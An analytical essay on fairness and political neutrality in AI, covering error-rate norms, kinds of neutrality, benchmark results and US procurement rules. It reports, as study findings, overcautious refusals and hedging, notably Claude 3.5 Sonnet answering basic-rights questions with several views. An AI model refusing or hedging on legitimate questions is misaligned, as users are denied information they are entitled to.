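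Calibration alone is also a weak safeguard. In the example with reoffenders, a tool could give everyone in group A a score of 50% and everyone in group B a score of 20%. It would be perfectly calibrated while judging people only by their group. Hedden doesn't claim that calibration is sufficient, and suggests that fairness may also require hiding group membership from the algorithm. But he describes a case in which these two requirements conflict, because the only thing known about a person's coin is which room the person is in. In that case, he is inclined to keep calibration and let the algorithm use the room as information.

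The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives error rates more weight. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she argues that equal predictive accuracy concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act. She prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which reflects how a tool balances the harm of jailing someone harmless against the harm of releasing someone dangerous. If the ratio differs between black and white defendants, someone ought to explain why. Hellman regards a difference as an important reason to suspect unfairness, but not as unfairness in itself, so her view is closer to Hedden's than it first appears.

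Even this measure has two versions, and the tool in the example is even-handed under only one of them. The first version compares the number of wrong flags with the number of missed reoffenders, and these are equal within each group, at 100 each in group A and 40 each in group B. But Hedden states Hellman's criterion in terms of rates, and the ratio of the wrong-flag rate to the missed-reoffender rate is 20% to 20% in group A and 5% to 20% in group B.

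Dai and Xiao would keep all the conflicting measures of fairness. They argue that each one expresses a view that some people hold, and that dropping it silences those people. A developer who aims at several measures is also less likely to produce a model that does well on one and badly at everything else. They recommend setting a tolerance for each measure and recording whose values it reflects.

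Reporting several measures is sensible, because each can reveal a problem that the others miss. But if a court tolerates a gap of five percentage points on every measure, the tool in the example fails on false positives, and the court still has to decide what to give up to fix it. Dai and Xiao accept that diverse measures could in principle avoid conflict, but reply that in practice a large set will almost inevitably conflict. They don't answer Hedden's question of how to recognise a measure that doesn't belong on the list.

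### Unbiased by a stated norm

Even a court that jailed defendants by lottery, with a 50% chance for everyone, would be biased by the norm that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. The lottery has no inductive bias, because it does not learn from data, and it does not use race. Harmless people face the same risk of jail in both groups, and reoffenders have the same chance of going free. But half of those jailed from group A would have reoffended, compared with only a fifth of those jailed from group B.

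Being free of every bias is therefore an incoherent goal for a decision-maker in that court, because the norms contradict one another when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. A decision-maker can still coherently aim to be unbiased by a stated norm. The lottery has equal false positive rates, and the original tool's flags mean the same thing in both groups. An auditor could check either claim. This is also a way out of the bias paradox, because a critic can accept that every learner makes assumptions and still object that a particular model breaks a norm it ought to meet.

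A court can calculate the trade-offs of each norm, but it can't choose between them by mathematics alone. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". In the example, keeping flags equally reliable and also equalising false positives at 5% means flagging 75 fewer harmless people but missing 300 more reoffenders in group A. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the court owes to defendants and to future victims.

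The right norm may also depend on what the system is used for. Waters and Honenberger suggest equal shares for emergency payments to citizens, similar error rates for loans and pre-trial release, and equal predictive accuracy for advertising. These suggestions are reasonable, but people who disagree about justice will disagree about some of them. A judge who decides without software has to choose among the same norms, and she is unlikely to know her own false positive rates.

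## What neutrality could mean for a model

A court can find out later which defendants reoffended, but no later record can fully settle whether a city should ban cars from its centre, because the answer depends partly on what the person asking values. People who want an unbiased answer to such a question from a chatbot usually want a neutral one, which favours neither side. A chatbot can be neutral in its aim, its procedure or its effect, and it can easily be neutral in one of these ways but not the others.

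### Aim, procedure and effect

Suppose the city holds a referendum on the ban. The chatbot is neutral in aim if its developer didn't build it to help either campaign. It is neutral in procedure if it applies the same rules to both, for example by agreeing to write a leaflet for either. It is neutral in effect if neither campaign gains votes at the other's expense because people used it.

These ideas come from a debate about governments. The American philosopher John Rawls wanted the state to be neutral in aim, meaning it would never act to promote one religion or philosophy of life over another. But he gave up neutrality of effect as impossible, because schools and other institutions inevitably influence which beliefs attract followers. In Dai and Xiao's summary of his view, trying to counteract this influence is futile. Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, points out that even basic freedoms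 have unequal effects. Dull ways of life lose followers when people are free to leave them, and liberals don't think anyone owes compensation for that loss.

The same problem arises for the chatbot. Say 1,000 undecided voters consult it, and it gives them the two best arguments on each side at equal length. Afterwards, 600 support the ban and 400 oppose it. To get an even split, the developer would have to weaken the case for the ban, and the chatbot would no longer apply the same rules to both sides.

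It isn't even clear which side the chatbot helped. If 550 of these voters would have supported the ban after reading the local newspaper instead, and 650 after talking to friends, then the chatbot gained the ban 50 votes compared with the newspaper and lost it 50 compared with friends. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that there are always different baselines like these, and no rational grounds for preferring one.

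Raz also wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", which people often quote to support aiming for partial neutrality. But according to Iwasa's *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010), Raz denied that a state could even approximate neutrality between ways of life. The two claims are compatible if neutrality has degrees only relative to a baseline. Against the newspaper baseline, a chatbot that shifts 10 votes is more neutral than one that shifts 50, but someone using another baseline may rank them the other way round.

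Neutrality of aim is easier to achieve, but it permits policies that plainly aren't neutral. Patten's example is a government that gives one church official status solely to make the state more popular, without judging which religion is true. Likewise, a developer might train its chatbot to be kind about whichever party is in power, solely to avoid trouble with regulators.

Patten therefore defends neutrality of treatment, which is close to what neutrality of procedure means here. For example, a town might let any group book its field for any sport. If many residents want to play softball and only a handful want to play cricket, the cricketers may never get a game. The town has still treated them neutrally, because they have the same right to the field as everyone else.

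### What people mistake for neutrality

A chatbot can be accurate without being neutral. It could list eight facts about road deaths in the city centre and leave out every fact about the ban's cost to shopkeepers. It could also be neutral but wrong, for instance by telling everyone that the vote is on Thursday when it is on Friday.

A chatbot can favour one side by giving both sides equal space. Suppose one campaign says a ban covers 12 streets, the other says 40, and the published plan lists 12. Giving both figures equal space helps the campaign that got it wrong. A chatbot can also favour a side by staying silent, for example if it stops discussing a councillor's expenses the week before a vote.

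Matching average public opinion doesn't make a chatbot neutral either. If 70% of residents support the ban and the chatbot recommends it to everyone, it takes the majority's side. If it recommends the ban to a random 70% of users and advises the rest against it, its answers match the city's opinions overall, but every user still gets a one-sided answer.

Neutrality differs from scoring at the centre of a political test. A centrist party might propose banning cars only at weekends, and a chatbot that recommends this compromise is siding with that party. A model can also score at the centre because its extreme answers cancel out. On a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right), a model that answers half the questions at −10 and half at 10 scores 0. *NewsBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI news reporting, separates neutrality from political lean. It first checks whether an answer is approximately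 neutral, and an answer that fails can still have "no clear lean" to the left or right.

### Hard cases

Scientists have established that human activity is warming the planet, but in some countries people's views on it follow party lines. A model that is neutral in procedure applies the same standard of evidence to each party's factual claims, so it will say that one side is wrong. It can still be neutral about whether to respond with a carbon tax, new nuclear plants or something else, since that depends on how people weigh costs and risks. A rule that calls for several viewpoints whenever people dispute the facts would instead let any party get equal space for a false claim by repeating it often enough.

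Nobody expects a neutral model to present the case for slavery, a moral question that was once disputed and is now settled. Patten's account can explain why. He bases neutrality on people's interest in a fair opportunity to live by their own values, so it doesn't protect views that deny others that opportunity. A slaveholder who demanded neutral treatment would be claiming a right that he refused to the people he enslaved. This reason would have been just as good in 1850, whereas a test based on how many people defend slavery would have required a model in America at that time to present both sides. Patten's account helps less with abortion, where the two sides disagree about whether the fetus has a claim to protection.

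Some political questions are debated in one country but settled in another. Britons argue about whether to keep the monarchy, while hardly any Americans want one. A model could follow the same rule in both countries, such as describing the options that people there are seriously considering, and give different answers. This doesn't require moral truth to differ between countries. Raz, in his Tanner Lectures, rejects the view that the merit of an action is relative to a society, but accepts that in Rome one should behave as the Romans do. The rule fails where people have stopped debating an option because the government jails anyone who proposes it.

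Developers also can't rely on a user's language to determine which political options are under debate in the user's country. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of 11 models, found that their political neutrality shifted with the language of the prompt. Some of that shift might be a reasonable adjustment to local debates, but a Mexican and a Spaniard who ask the same question in Spanish may need different answers because they live under different governments.

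The last case is a refusal that helps one side. If a chatbot writes attacks on one candidate but declines to write them about her opponent, it breaks neutrality of procedure. Refusing both requests is harder to judge. The philosopher Alan Montefiore described two children who each ask their father to support them in a quarrel. If he stays out of it, the older and stronger child will win, and the younger one may find this an odd kind of neutrality. Raz concluded that neutrality and fairness are different, and that acting neutrally is sometimes unfair. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the referendum similarly helps the stronger side if only one campaign can afford to send leaflets to every home.

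### Neutrality and moral truth

If slavery really is wrong, a model that presents it as an open question misleads people. Neutrality has this problem wherever moral claims can be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), perfectionists start with an objective account of a good human life and build their ethics or politics on it. A developer with a correct account of this kind would need a reason not to have its model teach it.

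One reason for a model not to press a moral view on its users is that its developers may be wrong about which account is true, and a widely used model would spread the error to millions of people. Another is respect for people's right to run their own lives. Mang (2013), in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, says many philosophers reject perfectionism on this ground, though he defends a moderate version of it. Neither reason justifies telling users that a question has no right answer merely because people disagree about it.

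Sometimes declining to take sides is also the accurate response. Raz accepted value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values, and that people can live well in ways that exclude one another. If a life in a convent and a life spent raising children can both be good, a model can decline to rank them without leaving out a true answer.

If no moral claims are true, it isn't true that models ought to be neutral. People could still agree on neutrality out of self-interest. Voters on the left and right might both prefer a neutral model to the risk of one that works for their opponents. But a party that expected to control the developers would not have this reason to agree.

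### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that a model can't be politically neutral even in theory. They say that any answer on a political topic takes some kind of position, and that the ideal of neutrality itself favours values such as tolerance and civility. Moderate views are political positions too, so there is no neutral point between left and right. Saying nothing favours the stronger side. Nobody could confirm that a model was neutral either, because the consequences of its answers are uncertain and its developer's true intentions are hidden.

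They also give practical reasons. People choose the training data and rate the model's answers, so their biases affect the model. Models also answer partly at random, so one that is neutral on average may still give a particular user a slanted answer.

The point about tolerance is right, but it only rules out a neutrality that rests on no values, which Patten doesn't claim to offer. He notes that people often have non-neutral reasons for being neutral, as when the United States stays out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship. Fisher and colleagues concede near the end of their paper that some forms of neutrality may be possible for anyone who accepts the values behind them.

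They draw on Iwasa for the claim that there is no neutral point. Iwasa makes a similar argument with numbers. If one citizen wants −4 units of some good and another wants 6, the state can provide 1, which is equally far from both. But if a third citizen wants exactly 1, that choice favours her, and no other number is equally far from all three. Iwasa adds that the state could come close to neutrality by providing 1,000 units, because the distances would be 1,004, 994 and 999, which are equal to within about 1%, but nobody would want that amount. This is a difficulty for a government because it has to settle on one amount, whereas a chatbot can explain all three citizens' reasons without recommending a number.

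The argument about silence shows that silence isn't neutral in effect, but Rawls had already given up on neutrality of effect. Neutrality may be hard to confirm without being impossible, and neutrality of procedure is fairly easy to test. An auditor can ask the model to write a leaflet for each campaign and compare the results.

Biased data and raters make neutrality hard to achieve in practice, but they don't prove that the bias is impossible to correct. If a model's answers vary randomly but are neutral on average, the model has no systematic bias, though a user who gets a slanted answer still has reason to complain.

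So the argument rules out perfect neutrality and neutrality of effect. A model could still apply the same stated rules to two named sides, even though somebody has to choose the sides and the rules.

### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues want developers to approximate neutrality, and they propose eight techniques for doing so. Some apply to a single answer, some to one system's behaviour over many answers, and some to the full range of available systems.

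| Level | Technique | How it works | A drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | It may withhold information people need, such as what their rights are |
| Answer | Avoidance | It says something related without answering | Users may find it confusing |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
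| Answer | Output transparency | It gives a biased answer and labels it as biased | The answer may still sway people |
| System | Uniform neutrality | It answers alike whoever asks, and treats similar topics alike | It can't adapt to the user |
| System | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own bias | It may reinforce that bias |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the system's biases | Publishing them doesn't remove them |
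| Range of systems | Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different biases compete | Users may get contradictory answers |

A model that avoids giving an opinion can still seem to take a side. If a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, the model might reply that schools currently get 30%, and some users would take this as approval of the figure.

Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on five qualities. One is fairness, which they define as impartial treatment of all viewpoints and use to measure how close a technique comes to true neutrality. They rate reflective neutrality and both kinds of transparency as failing on fairness, so these three are better described as alternatives to neutrality than as approximations of it. Reflective neutrality is also hard to distinguish from the flattery that makes people trust chatbots too much.

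The mathematical definition of neutrality through diversity requires the variance of the systems' answers to exceed some threshold, but systems that all lean the same way can meet that requirement. On the scale from −10 to 10, four systems at −4, −4, 4 and 4 have a variance of 16. So do four systems at −10, −10, −2 and −2, all of which lean left. A definition that also required the average to be near zero would exclude the second set but bring back the problem of deciding where the centre is.

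### How ten models answered

Fisher and colleagues also tested which techniques models were already using. Dai and Xiao say the test covered nine models and 7,314 queries, but the published results list ten models, all from 2024 or early 2025. Fisher's team decided in advance how a model should respond to each kind of question, and they call these choices subjective. The table shows the percentage of responses from four of the models that matched those choices.

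| Type of question | Desired response | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to vote | Direct answer | 89 | 93 | 91 | 91 |
| Universal rights | Direct answer | 65 | 8 | 65 | 21 |
| Harmful requests | Refusal | 100 | 93 | 70 | 17 |
| Political opinions | Several views | 99 | 98 | 92 | 69 |
| Conspiracy theories, asked in bad faith | Avoidance | 0 | 18 | 0 | 76 |

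Fisher and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o came closest overall to the desired behaviour. But GPT-4o also labelled every model's responses, including its own. Two people checked 15 responses from each set of questions, and the agreement rate was 75%.

The questions about rights came from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually responded with several views, which the researchers counted as excessive caution. That judgment seems fair for the right not to be enslaved. But the declaration also includes a right to paid holidays, and people who oppose that right might say that a direct "yes" took sides.

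Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a summary of the study, reports that open-source models showed more political bias overall. R1 took a side on 21% of the opinion questions and Llama on 8%, but the open models Qwen 2.5 (3%) and OLMo 2 (2%) did so less often than OpenAI's closed GPT-4o mini (6%).

### Judges, civil servants, reporters and mediators

Several jobs require neutrality, but not all of the same kind. Sofianopoulos (1995), in *Three Views of Political Philosophizing and the Idea of State Neutrality*, uses the examples of judges and football referees. A referee who awards a penalty may decide the match, but he remains neutral because he applies rules that bind him. A model can be neutral in this way if someone gives it rules, such as published criteria for scoring a school debate. No rulebook sets how much parking is worth giving up for cleaner air, so a model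 that ruled on the car ban would be applying its own values.

A mediator helps both parties reach their own agreement rather than ruling on the dispute, which requires hearing from both. When a woman tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, she is usually the only party present. If the chatbot treats her account as agreed fact, it has already taken her side.

Career civil servants draft policies for whichever party wins the election. They are neutral because they work equally hard for each government, even though any one document may be entirely partisan. A model could meet the same standard when a user asks for a campaign speech, as long as it would write an equally good one for her opponent. But unlike a civil servant, the model doesn't answer to an elected government.

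A reporter tells readers what happened and what each side says about it, including facts that embarrass one side. A reporter's role is probably the best one for a model asked about the referendum. But newspaper readers can compare a story with those in rival papers, while many chatbot users see only one answer.

The appropriate role therefore depends on the request. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from interviews with senior experts, who treated neutrality as a property of the question and answer together. The experts set separate standards for factual questions, requests to argue one side, questions with false or insulting premises, and questions about what people should do. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) instead bases neutrality on whether people on different sides approve of the answer.

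### Replacing bias with a standpoint

In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should largely stop asking whether language models are biased. They accept the term for systems that make decisions, because a law or benchmark can provide a standard for judging them. But they argue that no such standard exists when a model writes a story or discusses politics, and that calling the model biased wrongly implies that an unbiased position exists. They cite a review of 189 papers on bias in AI, 82% of which gave no working definition of the term.

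Murray-Rust and colleagues would ask what position a model's output reflects. They call this positionality, a term from feminist philosophy for the social position from which a person sees and speaks. A model has no life of its own, but the choices of its developers, raters and users give it a position. For each stage of building and using a model, they distinguish who the makers were, what the makers intended and what the system does. For example, the makers of a widely used collection of web text meant to filter out harmful material, but their filter also removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ people.

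The proposal opposes two other views. The first is that a model can speak from nowhere, with no position of its own, which is how Murray-Rust and colleagues say companies present their models. The second is the "view from everywhere" that Neuman suggests a model might offer in *Justice After Identity* (2026). Rawls had asked people to choose principles of justice as if they didn't know their own class, race or religion. Neuman suggests that a language model could approach impartiality from the opposite direction, because it represents many identities without having any of them. He recognises that it might merely average the opinions in its training text. Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that this "everywhere" is really a sample that particular people chose and filtered, so it still reflects a particular position, though one that is no longer recognised.

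They answer two objections to their view. The first is that philosophers developed the concept to help people whose knowledge others wrongly dismissed, so it may be wrong to apply it to corporate products. They respond that it can also expose the opposite error, giving a speaker too much credit. The second objection is that a model isn't a speaker who can answer for what it says. They reply that people treat it as one, and that the concept helps describe those conversations.

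Describing a model's standpoint would help users, just as knowing a roofer's interests helps his customer, provided the standpoint is stable enough to describe. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a study in which the framing of the conversation explained about 90% of the variation in models' answers to a political test. If that holds generally, a user would learn little about a model from a single description of its standpoint.

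They also overstate the difficulty of finding a standard. An auditor can swap the parties' names in a request to create the "counterfactual output" that they say discussions of ideology lack. If a model writes a speech for one party and refuses to write one for the other, a description of its standpoint could record the difference. The refused party would still have reason to call this bias, because the model broke a rule of equal treatment that its developer could have followed.

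## How neutrality is measured and required

An auditor can test whether a model treats two parties alike by swapping their names in a request. But a model that wrote two equally bad speeches, or refused to write either, would pass. Someone has to judge the content of the answers to determine whether they are also useful, and the available tests differ in who judges and what they look for.

### Maximum equal approval

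Wikipedia's policy on disputed subjects aims for articles that all the main participants would accept as an accurate account of their views. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, turned this aim into a measurement for chatbots. Researchers would survey people on each side of a dispute, and the most neutral answer would be the one that both sides approve of at the same rate, with that rate as high as possible. Stray calls this maximum equal approval. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, published by Stray, Yang, Luo and colleagues in May 2026, formalized the measure and tested it on a large scale.

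Suppose a chatbot could give three answers about the proposed car ban, and a survey finds these approval scores:

| Answer | Supporters of the ban | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Both sides score C equally, but both prefer B, so the definition rules C out. A stays in because supporters like it better than B. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. From these, the definition picks B, which has the smallest gap between the two sides' scores, |s₁ − s₂|.

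If researchers could test every possible wording, they would expect to find an answer on the frontier with exactly equal scores, and they would choose it under any reasonable measure of imbalance. With only a few answers, the choice of measure can matter. Suppose the only candidates score (0.90, 0.60) and (0.58, 0.62). A rule that minimises the gap selects the second, even though it scores 0.32 lower with one side and only 0.02 higher with the other. The first would be selected by maximising the lower score. Stray and colleagues tried both rules on their data, along with one based on ratios, and got similar results.

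### The approval study

The researchers chose 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers, and used one survey question per issue to define the sides. They adapted 200 prompts from Reddit posts, ten for each issue, ranging from neutral questions to strongly worded ones on either side. Five models answered every prompt with minimal instructions. GPT-5.4 wrote three extra answers to each prompt. Two argued for opposite sides, and the third was balanced, with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. This made 1,600 answers in all.

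The researchers then recruited 7,434 Americans online. Each participant stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

| Answers | Average score, conservative side | Average score, liberal side | Issues on which they were the most neutral |
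|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

Every model except Grok gave default answers that leaned liberal. With balanced answers, the average gap between the sides was less than 5%. People rated the balanced answers less than 10% lower on average than answers that argued for their own position, so a company that made its chatbot balanced would not necessarily drive partisan users away.

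Grok's default answers resemble answer C in the invented example. The two sides rated Grok's answers almost equally, but both preferred the balanced answers. Grok's average also hides large swings between topics. Its answers leaned liberal on abortion and affirmative action but conservative on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

The approval was mild. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, but 0.60 is closer to 0.5, which means neither agreeing nor disagreeing, than to 0.75, which means agreeing. Participants were also rating answers to other people's questions. Someone who types an angry question about immigration may like a balanced reply less than an onlooker does, and the default answers did score lower when the prompt was emotionally or politically charged.

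### What approval can miss

An approval test can reward flattery. Participants gave much higher scores to answers arguing for their own side than to those arguing for the other. Because the definition requires approval from both sides, a model can't do well by flattering one side at the other's expense, but it could still do well by flattering both.

An answer that meets this definition could also repeat a mistake both sides make. Suppose both campaigns believe that an earlier street closure reduced accidents, while police records show no change. An answer that mentions the records scores (0.60, 0.58) because neither side likes it. An answer that omits them scores (0.70, 0.69). Under the definition, the second answer is better, even though it leaves everyone misinformed about the closure.

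Stray and colleagues limit their study to disputes over values, such as whether to tax carbon, and leave out purely factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect each side to object to the other's misleading arguments, which would push models towards accuracy, but they have not tested this. These objections would not expose a false claim that both sides believe. The researchers also acknowledge that disputes over values still involve facts. People deciding what they think of a carbon tax, for example, usually want to know how far it would cut emissions.

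Another difficulty is that if approval alone decides what is neutral, a model should give an intolerant group more of what it wants. Conservatives rated the balanced answers on abortion 26% lower than answers that took their side, and liberals rated those on police funding 14% lower. One participant dismissed a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". The researchers reply that the balanced answers were not biased, since they always gave each side a paragraph, and that people disliked seeing the other side included at all. That explanation is sensible, but it defends the answers by how they were written rather than by the approval they won.

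Someone also has to decide which groups count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule based on group size. If a model has room for four views and the population is 1,000, any sufficiently like-minded group of at least 250 people would be guaranteed representation. The rule would not usually require a model to argue that the earth is flat. But in 1850 it would have required a model to represent slaveholders, who have no claim to neutral treatment on Patten's account. Stray and colleagues accept some exceptions, such as incitement to violence, but defend the general rule by arguing that factions shut out of democratic politics are likely to attack it.

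They also consider the objection that treating unequal groups equally preserves the advantage of the powerful. Their best reply is that the definition ignores the size of each side. If 90% of a city's residents support a ban and 10% oppose it, both sides' approval counts equally. This helps a group that is weak because it is small, but not a large group that is poor or badly organised.

### Slant, range of views and paired prompts

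Researchers have also asked people to judge answers in other ways. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had participants say whether an answer favoured Democrats or Republicans. In a study with 1,208 participants, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026) measured what share of the views within the Overton window an answer included. The Overton window is the range of views that people treat as acceptable in public debate. Stray and colleagues compare both methods with their own.

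The three methods can disagree about the same answers. Suppose there are five reasonable views of the car ban, and a chatbot could respond in any of these invented ways:

| Answer | Perceived slant | Views included | Approval from the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to discuss the ban | None | 0 of 5 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| Gives the best case for and against | None | 2 of 5 | 0.68, 0.67 |
| Explains all five views at length | None | 5 of 5 | 0.60, 0.59 |

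The test of slant can't distinguish between these answers. Counting views favours the third answer, because each added view raises the score. Measuring approval favours the second, because people may dislike an answer that is long or includes views they reject.

The test of slant also depends on the two parties being the right sides to compare. In the approval study, views on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main divide between liberals and conservatives, so an answer on either subject could be unfair to one side of the issue without seeming to favour a party. Counting views avoids this problem, but somebody has to decide which views belong on the list.

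OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their own tests of political bias. Stray and colleagues object that these tests measure only liberal or conservative slant in the American sense, do not include human ratings of the answers, and use words such as "balance" and "neutral" without defining them rigorously. Without human raters, a company can test new versions of its model quickly, but its results depend on whether its scoring matches what people on each side would consider fair.

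Tests that compare a model's answers to paired requests, such as requests to write a leaflet for each campaign, assume that both requests are equally reasonable, which is doubtful if one rests on a false claim.

A tester could also measure whether a model changes people's votes. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations about politics with several models raised people's stated intention to vote for Biden by up to two percentage points. But he opposes training models until such shifts disappear, because the models would then have to withhold good arguments.

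### The American order

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed that July, allows federal agencies to buy only language models built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful about facts, to "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty.

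The second principle is ideological neutrality. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and may not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

These two parts of the neutrality principle set different standards. The rule for developers concerns their aims, so it may not cover an unintended lean. GPT-5.4's default answers pleased liberals more than conservatives, but the approval study gives no evidence that OpenAI intended this. The requirement that models be neutral doesn't depend on intent, so an official could apply it to the same answers. The exception for accessible judgments also lets a developer openly build in a political view. The order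 told the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question.

The government argues that ideological aims make models less accurate. According to the order, DEI "displaces the commitment to truth in favor of preferred outcomes". Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers, and a model that refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. The order also says that the government does not generally wish to regulate private companies' models, and it presents the rules as a customer's choices about what to buy.

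Critics can reasonably object that an order singling out one side's ideology isn't itself neutral. Some of what the order lists under DEI, such as distorting facts about race or discriminating by sex, would be wrong by almost anyone's standard. But the list also includes "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which are subjects of both research and political dispute. Suppose an official asks a model why employers called back fewer applicants with distinctively black names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. An accurate answer would probably mention unconscious bias as a possible explanation, and the official might then find that the model had met the order's first principle by breaking its second.

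As worded, the rule covers other ideologies equally, and "such as" makes DEI only an example. A defender could add that the example comes from real failures. But officials who enforce the rule have a detailed description of one kind of violation and none of any other. If a later president kept the sentence and replaced "DEI" with "nationalism", supporters of the present order would have the same complaint.

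### From principles to contracts

In December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality principle, including the phrase "ideological dogmas", but omits the reference to DEI. Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for at least four things: its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model was built or how it performs, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. They can ask for more where a model's use calls for it, including the system prompt, a description of the content filters, and the results of bias tests. The guidance gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of such a test.

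The guidance does not choose a test or set a passing score. One vendor could submit results on perceived slant and another on paired prompts, so an agency would have no common measure for comparing them. Hickok (2026) objects in Lawfare that the guidance lets vendors evaluate their own models and provides only weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The flexibility is partly justified because, as the budget office points out, neutrality matters less than truthfulness for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

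The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, had more trouble turning the principles into a contract. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) describes the first draft, issued on March 6, 2026, which named diversity, equity and inclusion as examples of forbidden dogmas. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* warned that the draft gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure, so the government might treat a company's tests for demographic bias as ideological. That would be self-defeating, because the order counts racial discrimination as bias, and discovering that a model favours black or white names requires a demographic test like Gao and colleagues' résumé audit.

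A second draft in June was stricter. The first required contractors to "make commercial efforts to ensure" that a model complied, but the second dropped that qualification, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Suppliers said they couldn't promise that much. BSA, a software industry group, said the principles were infeasible to implement. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), argued that firms supplying other companies' models can answer only for what they control and "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which runs other developers' models on its own platform, asked the GSA to withdraw the rule, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

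The suppliers' point about control is a strong argument against requiring a guarantee. A reseller can't retrain a model, and even the developer can't guarantee every answer, because a model's answers are partly random. But resellers still have some responsibility, because they can run a test, pass on the developer's results and stop offering a model that fails.

The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. It applies when the government buys a language model or a product in which one is a material feature, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The clause drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and most of the language about unbiased AI principles. The replacement text, quoted by Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts to design, train,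 and configure the LLM" so that it prioritizes "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" when answering factual questions. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty. Contractors have seven days to tell the government about any material change that makes a model's answers significantly more biased.

The GSA may still run its own automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. In *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Will collected reactions to the clause. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the changes and said they showed how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but worried that officials could interpret "unsolicited ideological content"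 however they wanted. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause left some room for political pressure on vendors, but less than before.

McSherry's concern is hard to dismiss because the phrase has no obvious test. If a user asks about the history of the minimum wage and also receives an argument for raising it, the argument is plainly unsolicited. A sentence on how the policy affected black workers is a less clear case, since one official might consider it relevant history and another ideology. Vendors would learn more from a published set of example answers, with the government's verdict on each, than they do from the phrase.

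The Pentagon has kept the language of the original order. On October 20, 2026, its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent the armed services a memo saying that they must comply with the White House directives. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the memo came with three templates: one for choosing what a vendor must disclose, one for requesting those documents, and one with contract wording. Military buyers may adapt them to the risk of each purchase. A company that sells the same model to the Pentagon and the GSA may therefore have to satisfy the Pentagon that the model is ideologically neutral, while its GSA contract requires only reasonable efforts to make it accurate and objective.
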